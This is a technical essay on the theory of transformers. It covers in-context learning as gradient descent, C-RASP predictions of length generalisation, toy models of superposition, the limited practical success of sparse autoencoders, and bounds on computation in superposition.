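Language models can often do a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, even though their weights don't change. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues proposed that attention layers train a small model on the examples while processing the prompt.

Suppose the prompt contains N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a new input x, and the task is to predict y with a linear model W. Start with W = 0 and take one step of gradient descent on the squared error (1/2N) Σᵢ |Wxᵢ − yᵢ|². With a learning rate of η, the step gives W = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ, so the prediction for x is

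(η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ · x).

Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights. If the keys are the example inputs xᵢ, the query is x, and the values are (η/N)yᵢ, the layer outputs the same sum.

For example, suppose the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3 and the learning rate is 0.4, so η/N = 0.2. The scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, and the values are 0.4 and 0.8. The output is 3 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.8 = 6, which is correct for y = 2x. The layer isn't always this accurate, because its learning rate is fixed. If both pairs were (1, 2), it would predict 2.4 instead of 6.

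When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, its predictions were nearly the same as those of one well-tuned gradient step. Deeper networks matched GD++, a faster variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs between steps. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) proves that, for one linear attention layer, the weights with the lowest training error carry out a gradient step rescaled to suit the distribution of inputs. This result is stronger than a construction, but it leaves open whether training reaches those weights.

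In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi argue that this evidence doesn't carry over to language models. The small networks were trained on in-context regression itself, while language models pick up in-context learning from predicting ordinary text. The hand-built weights also look unlike those of real language models. Finally, the order of the examples affects a language model's answers but not the gradient step, which is a sum over the examples.

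They also compared LLaMA-7B's answers after reading examples with its answers after actual gradient-descent training on the same examples. The two methods differed in performance and in how they changed the model's output probabilities, and the results varied with the dataset and the number of examples. They concluded that the gradient-descent account was still an open hypothesis.

The LLaMA comparison is weaker evidence than it might seem, because it changed the model's own weights. In the construction, gradient descent trains a much smaller model that exists only in the activations, so the two procedures could differ even if the hypothesis were right. The objection about training data is more serious. A network trained only on linear regression would be expected to learn a regression method, which tells us little about what next-word prediction produces.

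Researchers found another mechanism for in-context learning, the induction head, by inspecting language models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. Such heads occur in pretrained models of many sizes. The gradient-descent construction was a good reason to look for heads that compare inputs and pass on answers, but not a good reason to assume that any head of this kind was doing regression.

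### Predicting length generalisation

Expressivity theory has been more successful at predicting length generalisation, the ability to handle inputs longer than any in the training data. The work began with RASP, a programming language from 2021 whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) conjectured that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs if a short program in a restricted version of RASP solves the task at every length. The conjecture led to the first strong length generalisation on parity and addition by transformers trained from scratch.

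A later version, C-RASP, is easier to analyse. Its programs can move information between positions only by counting how many positions so far satisfy some condition, which attention can do by averaging. For example, a program can check whether a string of brackets is balanced by checking that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and that the totals match at the end. Computing majority is just as simple. Computing parity is impossible because C-RASP can compare counts but can't test whether a count is odd.

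*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proved that an idealised learner generalises on tasks with a C-RASP program, and found that real training mostly followed the same pattern. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) notes that tasks in TC0 can differ greatly in how well transformers generalise on them, and that these differences are in line with C-RASP.

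Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories on a common set of tasks. They trained transformers on inputs of up to 32 items and tested them on inputs of up to 256. They counted a task as easy if at least one run succeeded across 27 architectures, each trained from five random starts. The table shows the results for C-RASP and TC0, along with a baseline that always predicts failure.

| Prediction method | "Easy" predictions that were right | "Hard" predictions that were right | Total |
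|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 5 of 7 | 8 of 9 | 13 of 16 |
| TC0 | 6 of 14 | 2 of 2 | 8 of 16 |
| Always predict "hard" | None made | 10 of 16 | 10 of 16 |

C-RASP clearly beats the baseline, though the margin is only three correct predictions across 16 tasks. TC0 does worse than the baseline because membership in TC0 only means that the theorem doesn't rule a task out. Across all the theories, Altabaa and colleagues found that predictions of failure were more reliable than predictions of success. A correct prediction can still have the wrong explanation. For instance, C-RASP correctly predicts that transformers fail on parity, but a network that can't fit even eight-bit strings is failing at training before length becomes an issue.

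C-RASP's one wrong prediction of failure was for the task that an induction head performs, which transformers learned and generalised in five of the 27 architectures. C-RASP programs can't look up a position by its content, and Altabaa and colleagues proved that on some lookup tasks these programs must be exponentially larger than a single ordinary attention head. Anyone who had used C-RASP to decide which mechanisms to look for would have excluded the induction head, one of the most important circuits found so far.

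The theory also leaves open how much training is enough. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) discusses restricted versions of parity that do have C-RASP programs. Transformers should eventually generalise on them, but may need an astronomically large number of examples. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) starts to fill this gap. It uses the C-RASP programs themselves to derive limits on the number of examples needed, which helps explain why simple bracket matching is easy to learn.

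None of this transfers well to large language models. Altabaa and colleagues tested five of them on 17 of the tasks with reasoning turned off, and C-RASP predicted 12 of the results correctly. Always predicting failure would have got 15 right, because the models succeeded on only two tasks at the longest length. They failed on majority, which much smaller transformers had learned easily. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks, as the theory of chain of thought would suggest.

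## How a toy model of superposition shaped interpretability research

A small experiment on artificial data changed what many interpretability researchers worked on. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks that stored more features than they had dimensions. Within about a year, Anthropic had built a tool to separate features stored this way in language models, and other laboratories were soon working on it too. The original result has held up well, but the tool has performed worse than its builders hoped.

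The experiment offered an explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model, for example, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In representational superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons. It can't give each feature its own neuron, so some neurons would respond to several features.

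The explanation relies on the linear representation hypothesis, under which each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations. The activations are then a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The dot product of the activations with a feature's direction estimates that feature's strength.

### Room for extra directions

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles to each other. It has room for many more if the angles only have to be close to right angles. Two random vectors of length 1 usually have a dot product of about 1/√d, and the chance that it exceeds ε in size is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). M vectors form fewer than M²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is less than M²e^(−dε²/2). This is at most 1 when

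M ≤ e^(dε²/4),

so at least one set of that many vectors has no bad pairs. As in Shannon's proof about codes, a random choice shows that a good arrangement exists.

Interpretability researchers usually cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to show that a space can hold more nearly perpendicular vectors than it has dimensions. Under the lemma, M + 1 points can be mapped into d dimensions with every squared distance changed by at most a fraction δ, provided that d is at least a constant times log(M + 1)/δ². *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) applies it to M perpendicular unit vectors and the origin. When δ is small, the vectors' lengths and the distances between them barely change, so their dot products stay close to zero and the vectors stay nearly perpendicular. The paper notes that the lemma is about a prescribed set of points, not semantic features.

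The number of directions grows exponentially with d, but the exponent can be tiny. For 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, and overlaps of at most 0.1, the formula above guarantees only six vectors, although the ordinary axes already provide 768. Allowing overlaps of 0.3 raises the guarantee to about 32 million. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) gives an upper limit of about 10^100 vectors for overlaps of 0.1, and describes estimates of this kind as "quite useless". How many directions a real layer can hold therefore depends heavily on how much overlap the network can tolerate.

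### Why sparsity makes overlap tolerable

If two directions have a dot product of 0.1, a feature with strength 1 along one adds 0.1 to the reading along the other. When k features are active, these errors partly cancel because some are positive and some negative, so the total error is about √k times the typical overlap. *Some costs of superposition* estimates that the signal stays above the noise as long as fewer than d/(8 ln m) of the m features are active, where d is the number of dimensions. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, that limit is about 37.

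The exponential growth also depends on k staying fixed as the number of features, m, increases. If each feature instead has a fixed probability p of being active, the number of active features grows with m. Elhage and colleagues used a known lower bound to show that the number of dimensions, d, must then be at least proportional to −mp log p, so the number of features can grow only linearly with d. If the constant of proportionality is 1 and each feature is active on one input in a thousand, the limit is about 145 features per dimension.

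Reading the features back out with a linear decoder requires more dimensions. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish linear representation, where the activations are a sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility, where one dot product recovers each feature. With unrestricted decoding, O(k log(m/k)) dimensions are enough. Linear decoding needs Ω((k²/log k) log(m/k)), and O(k² log m) is enough, so doubling the number of active features nearly quadruples the dimensions required. Adding a bias and an activation function to the decoder doesn't help much. The estimate of 37 is more generous because it assumes typical errors, while Garg and colleagues require every combination of k features to work. For a fixed k, the number of linearly accessible features a layer can hold still grows exponentially with its number of dimensions.

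### The 2022 toy model

The toy network takes m features as input. Each is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes them into d numbers and tries to restore them:

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W is the direction for feature i. Training minimises the average of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

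Without the ReLU, the network keeps only the d most important features. With the ReLU, it does the same if the features are usually active, but it stores more than d if they are sparse enough. In the paper's example with five features and two dimensions, the network stored two features at right angles when the features were dense. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

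We can see why by putting two equally important features in one dimension. The network sets h = x₁ − x₂ and outputs ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If the first feature is 0.8 and the second is 0, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If the features are 0.8 and 0.5, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, and both are wrong. Errors happen only when both features are active, so if each is active with probability p, the average squared error is p²/3.

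The network could instead store the first feature perfectly and always guess the average value of the second. The error would then be p/3 − p²/4, which is larger whenever p is below 4/7. At 90% sparsity, sharing the dimension gives an error of 0.0033, compared with 0.031 for dropping a feature. The two error curves cross at an angle, so the better solution switches abruptly as sparsity rises, and Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change. (Tom McGrath of DeepMind, in a comment published with the paper, found a third solution at low sparsity, with nearly equal weights for the two features.)

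The pentagon works similarly. Each direction has a dot product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. ReLU removes the negative interference when one feature is active, and a negative bias reduces the positive interference.

The toy model is better evidence than a network with hand-set weights because its weights were learned in training, and researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the main results. But the experimenters chose the data and assumed that features are sparse, outnumber the neurons and vary in importance. In most of the experiments, the features were also independent.

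The toy model's results also depend on its loss function. *Alternative Models of Superposition* describes a version of the model that penalises errors only on active features and fits dozens of features into two dimensions without a ReLU.

Elhage and colleagues were fairly careful in their claims about real models. They hypothesised that real networks noisily simulate much larger sparse networks, and noted that polysemantic neurons are consistent with this. They expected superposition itself to generalise but were much less sure about the geometric patterns, and they listed how realistic the toy models are as an open question. They also showed that a toy network can compute absolute values in superposition, which is a separate claim from showing that it can store features in superposition.

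### From the toy model to sparse autoencoders

The paper proposed three ways to deal with superposition: train models without it, find the feature directions in an ordinary model after training, or combine the two. A complete list of features might let researchers check whether any feature is involved in harmful behaviour. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described Anthropic's research as "focused on trying to resolve the challenge of superposition". Olah hoped that a complete set of features would eventually support claims such as "a model will never lie", but called the idea vague and highly speculative. In the same month, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) included a note on tackling superposition with dictionary learning, a family of methods for finding feature directions.

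That autumn, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reported that networks trained to activate only one neuron at a time, and which therefore had no superposition, still had polysemantic neurons. Suppose that four equally common situations each require a different next token, and a single neuron either fires or doesn't. If it fires for one situation, the average prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favors the polysemantic neuron. Language models train on prediction loss, but the toy model had used squared error, which doesn't create the same pressure. The toy model had suggested training without superposition as a remedy for polysemanticity, and within a year experiments showed that this didn't carry over to language models.

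They turned to sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ, with fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ).

Each dᵢ is a learned direction of length 1, fᵢ is its strength, and eᵢ and cᵢ are the weights and bias used to compute fᵢ. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty proportional to Σᵢ fᵢ, which keeps most strengths at zero. There are usually many more directions than neurons.

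Bricken and colleagues noted that sparse features can be stored in fewer dimensions but are hard to recover, since solving the problem exactly is computationally intractable. They chose a weak method because a stronger one might find features that the network itself couldn't use. They also found no satisfactory measure of success, so they relied on inspection, reconstruction error, how often features fired and tests on toy models with known features.

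They applied the method to 512 neurons in a one-layer language model, learning between 512 and 131,072 features from eight billion activation vectors. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic script, and a second model trained from a different random start had a similar feature. No single neuron matched the feature, so a researcher looking only at neurons would have missed it.

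Other groups adopted sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale them and to study their basic science. By 2024, researchers had used them to extract millions of features from large models, and many of these features were easier to interpret than neurons.

### Features that are not single directions

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The strong version is that directions are the best description of every concept, and the weak version is that they describe some concepts. Linear probes support the weak version, as do experiments that change behaviour by adding a direction to the activations. Bhalla and colleagues found curved surfaces for days of the week and colours, which is evidence against the strong version.

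Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can appear even when a network has enough neurons for all its features, and that dictionary learning can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. So the Arabic feature is good evidence for a meaningful direction, but weaker evidence that the model had too few neurons for all its features.

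### Tests on practical tasks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether sparse autoencoders help with a task people care about. The task was to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open language model, from its activations at layer 20. They compared a standard linear probe, which learns a weight for every activation dimension from labelled examples, with a probe that used only a few autoencoder features. They expected these features to capture the relevant concepts and ignore accidental patterns, so that the second probe would cope better with unfamiliar inputs.

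They used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation, plus 3,850 from a different distribution. These 3,850 came from other datasets and contained new jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's safety training. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to rewrite a dangerous question in capital letters.

| Probe | Training data and similar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
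|---|---|---|
| All dimensions of the activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One autoencoder feature | Failed to fit the training data | Much worse |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Good | Distinctly worse |

Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, and it did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than a probe on the original activations. This is probably the most informative result, because the two probes should have worked equally well if harmful intent were just a mixture of many smaller features and the autoencoder had captured them all. The autoencoder seems to have lost some of the information the probe needed.

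The autoencoder did help to clean up the dataset by revealing formatting differences, such as prompts ending in brackets, that a probe could exploit. But the team gave fundamental work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. They also drew on other groups' disappointing results on probing, removing knowledge and steering models.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probing with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifted inputs. Autoencoder probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team wrote that they were repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong baseline. They also warned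 that lower reconstruction error may not mean better performance on practical tasks.

More favourable results have come from tracing mechanisms and from changes to training. Garg and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used learned features to explain how a language model writes rhyming poems. The model activated features for possible rhyme words before it began the line, which the researchers would not have known to look for from a labelled dataset. Suppressing one of these features changed how the line ended.

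*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) responds to the DeepMind result. It adds random masking during training, with probabilities between 20% and 50%, to discourage the autoencoder from learning shortcuts. In tests on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, masking improved probes that used a few features, including on eight datasets of unfamiliar inputs. Some of the problems can therefore be fixed, but improving on earlier autoencoders is easier than beating a good linear probe.

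### Where the argument was weak

The reasoning that led from the toy model to the tool goes roughly as follows:

1. A layer has room for more features than dimensions if few are active at once.
2. Training makes use of that room when features are sparse.
3. Language models have many sparse features, and each one is a direction.
4. A sparse autoencoder trained on a model's activations recovers those directions.
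5. **Thus:** a sparse autoencoder can give us a list of the features a language model uses.

The first premise is a theorem, and the toy experiments support the second for the data and losses they used. The third is partly true, because many concepts have useful directions but some don't. The fourth has the least support, because it can fail even if the other three hold.

Suppose that features A and B have perpendicular directions, and B never occurs without A, as "Arabic prefix" never occurs without "Arabic script". When both have strength 1, the correct description uses both directions, and the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single direction halfway between them reproduces the same activations with a strength of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41. Since the reconstruction is perfect either way, the autoencoder does better by learning one direction for A alone and another for A and B together.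 Researchers call this feature absorption. The Arabic feature may be an example, because it didn't fire on a common Arabic prefix, "al-", in exactly the places where another Arabic feature did.

The difficulty here is learning the right directions from the activations alone. Training rewards the autoencoder for low error and few active features, and the features the network uses may not be the ones that score best. The problem doesn't come from a shortage of dimensions, so a better theorem about storage wouldn't have revealed it. The simple encoder isn't necessarily to blame either. If the network's next layer reads features with dot products, the directions must be far enough apart for the autoencoder to read them the same way.

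Critics can still hold the toy model partly responsible. Its inputs were lists of separate features, so a tool always had a correct answer to recover. Language models may have no such list, and Smith and colleagues doubt that a set of "true concepts" exists. Testing autoencoders on toy models couldn't settle this because those models also had a list of features built in. Most of the experiments used independent features, which also hid the absorption problem. Elhage and colleagues did study correlated features, however, and found that a network without enough room merges two of them into one direction.

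Defenders can reply that the 2022 paper stated these assumptions and warned that finding the directions in a large model would be difficult. Sparse autoencoders then revealed structure that was not visible in individual neurons. Harmful intent is also a hard test for them, because the linear probe had thousands of labelled examples of that concept, and autoencoders are most useful when nobody knows what to label. These points are a good defence of using sparse autoencoders for exploration, but they lend less support to the original hope of listing every feature, since a list with unknown gaps can't show that a model lacks a harmful feature.

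On balance, the toy model gave researchers good reason to look for directions that don't match neurons, and they found many. It misled them mainly by making recovery look like a well-defined problem with a known kind of answer. Their larger mistake was to scale up the tool before testing it against simple baselines. Smith and colleagues needed only a few thousand labelled prompts and a linear probe to run that test.

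## How a network could compute more functions than it has neurons

Storing more features than dimensions is useful to a network only if its later layers can compute with them. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* (Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, 2024) proposed studying this with the task from the first section, in which a layer has to compute the AND of every pair of m yes-or-no features. At most k features are on (1) at once, and the rest are off (0). *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) calls this task universal AND and solves it by letting the pairs share neurons.

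AND is a good gate to start with because the other two-input gates follow from it by addition and subtraction. If xy is the AND of x and y, then x OR y is x + y − xy, and x XOR y (exactly one of the two) is x + y − 2xy. So if later layers can read every AND, they can read every two-input gate.

### Sharing neurons between pairs

The obvious solution gives each pair of features its own neuron, which computes ReLU(x + y − 1). With 1,000 features, that takes 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues keep the bias of −1 but connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 for each. As in the voting network for athletes' names, a neuron outputs 0 if at most one of its features is on and 1 if two are. To read the AND of features a and b, we average the outputs of all the neurons that connect to both.

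For example, suppose the layer has 10,000 neurons and each feature connects to each neuron with a probability of 0.05. A neuron then has about 50 features and serves about 1,225 pairs. About 10,000 × 0.05² = 25 neurons connect to both a and b, and their average depends on which features are on:

- If only a and b are on, all 25 neurons output 1, so the reading is 1.
- If a and an unrelated feature c are on, a neuron fires only if it also connects to c. About 1.25 of the 25 do, so the reading is about 0.05.
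- If a and b are off but two other features are on, a neuron fires only if it connects to both of those. The reading is about 0.0025.

A single neuron can't distinguish its 1,225 pairs, but the 25 neurons for a and b share few other features, so averaging them removes most of the interference. This works only if few features are on. If a is on, b is off and ten other features are on, the reading is about 0.5, halfway between the two answers.

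These readings are averages, and about 110 of the 499,500 pairs in this example share fewer than ten neurons. Even for a typical pair, one or two of the other 998 features connect to at least six of the 25 shared neurons, which gives a reading of 0.24 or more. The theorem has to cover every pair and every allowed input, so its proof leaves a much larger margin. The construction in the proof connects each feature to each of the D neurons in a layer with probability log² m/√D, so each pair shares about log⁴ m neurons. For m = 1,000 features, that is nearly 10,000 neurons per pair instead of 25.

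For fixed k, the proof bounds the error by a constant times log⁴ m/√D, which gives the width of log⁸ m/ε² from the first section. If we ignore the constant and the allowed error ε, that is 25 billion neurons for a million features. Much of that number seems to come from generous rounding. The largest error term in the proof sketch is only of order log² m/√D, and keeping it below ε takes about log⁴ m/ε² neurons, or 160,000 for a million features on the same assumptions. So the construction is probably much more practical than the published formula suggests.

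### Overlapping inputs and random weights

So far each feature has had its own input slot. In a real layer, the features would probably arrive as overlapping directions, which is how the toy model of superposition learned to store them. The layer can estimate each feature with a dot product and pass the estimates to the same random subsets. Both steps are linear, so one weight matrix can combine them.

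However, even when a feature is off, its estimate contains some noise from the features that are on, and each neuron adds up the noise from its whole subset. This raises the required width from a power of log m to about √m/ε², times some logarithms. (The paper's abstract gives m^(2/3) for this task, but its theorem and the survey by Shi and colleagues give √m.) The required width is still far less than the number of pairs, which grows as m².

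Random weights also work. Hänni and colleagues proved that if each feature has its own input slot, a wide enough layer with random weights computes every pairwise AND, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√D. To read the AND of a and b, we add the outputs of the neurons whose weights for a and b have the same sign and subtract the outputs of the others. If only a is on, b's weight has no effect, so the two groups' outputs cancel on average. If both are on, their weights reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second. With weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, the average output is about 0.80 in the first group and 0.33 in the second.

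Hänni and colleagues argue that real networks may well contain the construction, since those networks start from random weights. But the theorem also means a researcher can find an AND in a layer's activations that the rest of the network never uses.

### Error correction

A deeper network has to use the results of one layer as inputs to the next, and the errors can accumulate. Choosing better directions can't remove them entirely. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a lower limit on the cross-talk between F features in D dimensions. If a linear readout returns 1 for its own feature, the average square of what it picks up from each other feature is at least

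(F − D) / (D(F − 1)).

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this is 0.0009, so the typical cross-talk from one active feature is at least 0.03. A nonlinear step can still remove the error, because a yes-or-no feature has only two correct values. For instance, the function 2·ReLU(x − ¼) − 2·ReLU(x − ¾) turns anything below ¼ into 0 and anything above ¾ into 1.

Doing this separately for each feature would take 2m neurons, which would defeat the purpose. Hänni and colleagues instead apply a rounding function to random combinations of features whose coefficients are −1, 0 or 1. The correct value of each combination is a whole number, so rounding removes small errors, and the network can then recover a cleaner version of all the features. They put a correction layer of this kind after each layer of ANDs. The method requires features to be either on or off, because a continuous quantity such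 as brightness has no short list of correct values to round to.

With error correction, a network can imitate a logic circuit with L layers of m gates each. The network needs 2L layers and a width of about m^(2/3)k², times logarithmic factors, and it may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues describe the argument as a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

Because of the factor k², the network is narrower than the logic circuit only if m^(2/3)k² < m, which requires m > k⁶. With ten features on at once, the logic circuit must have more than a million gates per layer for the construction to save any neurons, even ignoring the logarithmic factors.

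### How many functions fit

The lower bound from Adler and Shavit limits how far anyone could improve on these constructions. Suppose one architecture must be able to produce m′ different ANDs in any order, by changing only its weights. Each of the m′! orders needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(m′!) bits, which is roughly m′ log₂ m′. For a million ANDs, log₂(m′!) is 18.5 million bits. A network D neurons wide with two layers of eight-bit weights holds 16D² bits, so D must be at least 1,075.

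This argument holds however the network works inside, so better wiring or a different activation function won't get around it. A more careful version allows the network to be wrong on a fraction of the inputs.

Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to the bound. It sorts the inputs by how many outputs they affect. An input that affects few outputs gets a separate channel to each of them, and the channels share neurons. Inputs that affect many outputs go through a common code. The network then applies a threshold and re-encodes the exact answers, so errors don't build up no matter how many of these networks are chained together.

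| Task | Neurons, ignoring constant factors | For m′ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Store m′ features, with few on at once | log m′ | 20 |
| Compute m′ ANDs in any chosen order: lower bound | √(m′ log m′) | 4,500 |
| The same task: construction by Adler and Shavit | √m′ · log m′ | 20,000 |
| Compute m′ ANDs with one neuron each | m′ | 1,000,000 |

The number of functions a layer of D neurons can compute on this task grows no faster than D²/log D, although its storage capacity grows exponentially with D. For 1,000 neurons, D²/log D is about 100,000. According to Adler and Shavit, earlier work had not ruled out exponential growth in the number of computable functions.

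The construction in the table assumes that at most two inputs are on. Allowing up to v inputs to be on multiplies the number of neurons by about v·2^v·log m. For ten inputs, that factor is more than 10,000 even before the logarithm. Sparsity seems to be essential, because without any limit on how many inputs are on, computing the ANDs in a single layer with even slightly fewer neurons than outputs would refute the orthogonal vectors conjecture, a standard assumption in complexity theory.

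Universal AND doesn't break the lower bound because, as Shi and colleagues explain, it is a different task. A million pairs come from only 1,415 features, so √m is about 38, compared with 4,500 in the table. But Universal AND has one fixed set of outputs, so the layer's weights don't have to specify an order. The readout specifies which AND goes where, and the neuron count leaves it out. In a real network, the next layer would have to do the readout with its own weights, so Adler and Shavit's limit is probably the better guide to how many particular functions a network can compute.

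### Working out the constants

The widths in the table omit constant factors. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) works out the constants for a related problem, in which a layer stores m features as random directions and a separate threshold neuron reads each AND directly from the stored vector. The constants show how many dimensions the stored vector needs, but the setup isn't computation in superposition as defined here because it saves no neurons.

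If log k is negligible compared with log m, the network needs between 2k ln m and 16k ln m dimensions. The number depends on whether each neuron's threshold is halfway between the two answers or in the best place, and on whether we want the expected number of errors to approach zero or only want all the outputs to be right with high probability. Making the expected number of errors approach zero is the stricter requirement because the ANDs share feature readings. One unusually bad reading can spoil many outputs at once, so rare failures raise the average considerably.

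For a million features with 20 on at once, these limits give about 550 to 4,400 dimensions. But ln 20 is 3.0 and ln 1,000,000 is 13.8, so log k isn't really negligible. The fuller formulas from Li and colleagues give about 3,200 to 5,400. The gap between the strictest and most lenient requirements shrinks from eightfold to less than twofold, and the lowest estimate rises almost sixfold. The fuller formulas are also asymptotic, but they are much closer to a testable prediction for a layer of realistic size.

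### From gates to small circuits

In an October 2024 LessWrong post, Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel of Apollo Research generalised the construction from AND gates to arbitrary small networks, or circuits, embedding many of them in one large network. The method resembles universal AND. Each neuron of a small circuit has copies in several large neurons, each large neuron serves many circuits, and averaging over the copies recovers the right value if few circuits are active. Bushnaq and Mendel concluded that the number of circuits that fit depends on how many weights the large network has, not on how many neurons.

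Their noise estimate was right for one layer but wrong for several, because the errors grew too quickly from layer to layer. Bushnaq and a new co-author posted a corrected version in June 2025. Suppose that each circuit has d neurons per layer, the large network has D, and z circuits are active at once. Noise then arises in two steps:

1. An active circuit's signal leaks into inactive circuits that share neurons with it. The typical error in an inactive circuit is about √(zd/D).
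2. In the next layer, the weights of the inactive circuits pass some of this leaked signal back to the active ones. An inactive circuit has no activity of its own, but its weights are always present, so all T circuits contribute. This adds an error of about √(zTd²/D²).

The second error is larger, and it doesn't appear until the second layer, so a single-layer experiment can't detect it.

Without protection, each layer would multiply the error by about √(Td/D), which is greater than 1 whenever the circuits have more neurons in total than the network. In the corrected design, neurons that belong only to inactive circuits have inputs below zero, where ReLU is flat, so they output zero as long as the noise is small. The design also allows two circuits to share at most one large neuron for each of their own neurons, and it changes the assignment at every layer.

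Keeping the error small in every circuit on every allowed input requires z²T log(T)·d²/D² to be small. Ignoring logarithms, the number of circuits can therefore reach about

T = D²/(z²d²).

The October estimate had z where this one has z², so with ten active circuits the corrected capacity is ten times smaller. The main conclusion still holds. T circuits contain Td² weights per layer and the large network has D², so under the corrected formula the network can use a large share of its weights when few circuits are active.

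### Rotations in a network of width 1,000

In December 2025, Bushnaq and his co-author tested the formula with weights set by hand. Each circuit takes a two-dimensional vector and, if a yes-or-no indicator is on, rotates it by the circuit's own fixed angle in each of five layers. When the indicator is on, one neuron for each coordinate r of the rotated vector computes ReLU(r + 1), and the readout subtracts the 1. When it is off, these neurons compute ReLU(−1) = 0. Two more neurons pass the indicator to the next layer through a rounding function that removes errors of up to 0.25, so each circuit needs four neurons per layer.

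A network of width 1,000 has room for 250 such circuits if each has its own neurons. For one active circuit, the formula suggests (1,000/4)² = 62,500. Bushnaq and his co-author tried 557, and the network was already struggling:

| Active circuits | Rotations for which the average circuit beat guessing | Rotations for which every circuit beat guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 2 | At least 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
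| 3 | At least 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Their more detailed error formula gives a mean squared error of about 0.03 after five rotations with one active circuit. In the test, the average circuit was no better than guessing by that point, with an error of about 1.

The formula assumes that neurons outside the active circuits stay silent. In this network each circuit neuron had six copies, so each large neuron belonged to about 13 circuits and added up the leaked signals from all of them. If the sum is large enough, a neuron that should be silent switches on. It then lets through more noise, which switches on other neurons, a process Bushnaq and his co-author call a seizure.

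Some of the missing capacity is lost because keeping the indicator readings accurate takes more copies, which leaves room for fewer circuits. An inactive circuit that shares one neuron with each of z active circuits has an indicator reading of z/S, where S is the number of copies. To guarantee a reading within the tolerance of 0.25, S must be at least 4z. Each circuit neuron has its copies among 250 large neurons, which form 31,125 pairs, and no two circuits can use the same pair. The number of circuits, T, is therefore at most 31,125 divided by S(S − 1)/2. With S = 4z, that gives 5,187 circuits for one active circuit, 1,111 for two and 163 for five. With five active circuits, giving each circuit its own neurons would be better. These are upper limits, since the indicator readings aren't the only constraint.

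In a comment on the results, one of the two reported that the construction works when T(d/D)² is below about 0.004. At this size, the limit is 0.004 × 62,500 = 250 circuits, the same number that fit without sharing neurons. The rule allows 0.004(D/d)² circuits, compared with D/d without sharing, so superposition fits more circuits only when D/d exceeds 250. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, it would allow about 4,200 circuits of width 4 instead of 1,024, but only 42 circuits of width 40 instead of 102.

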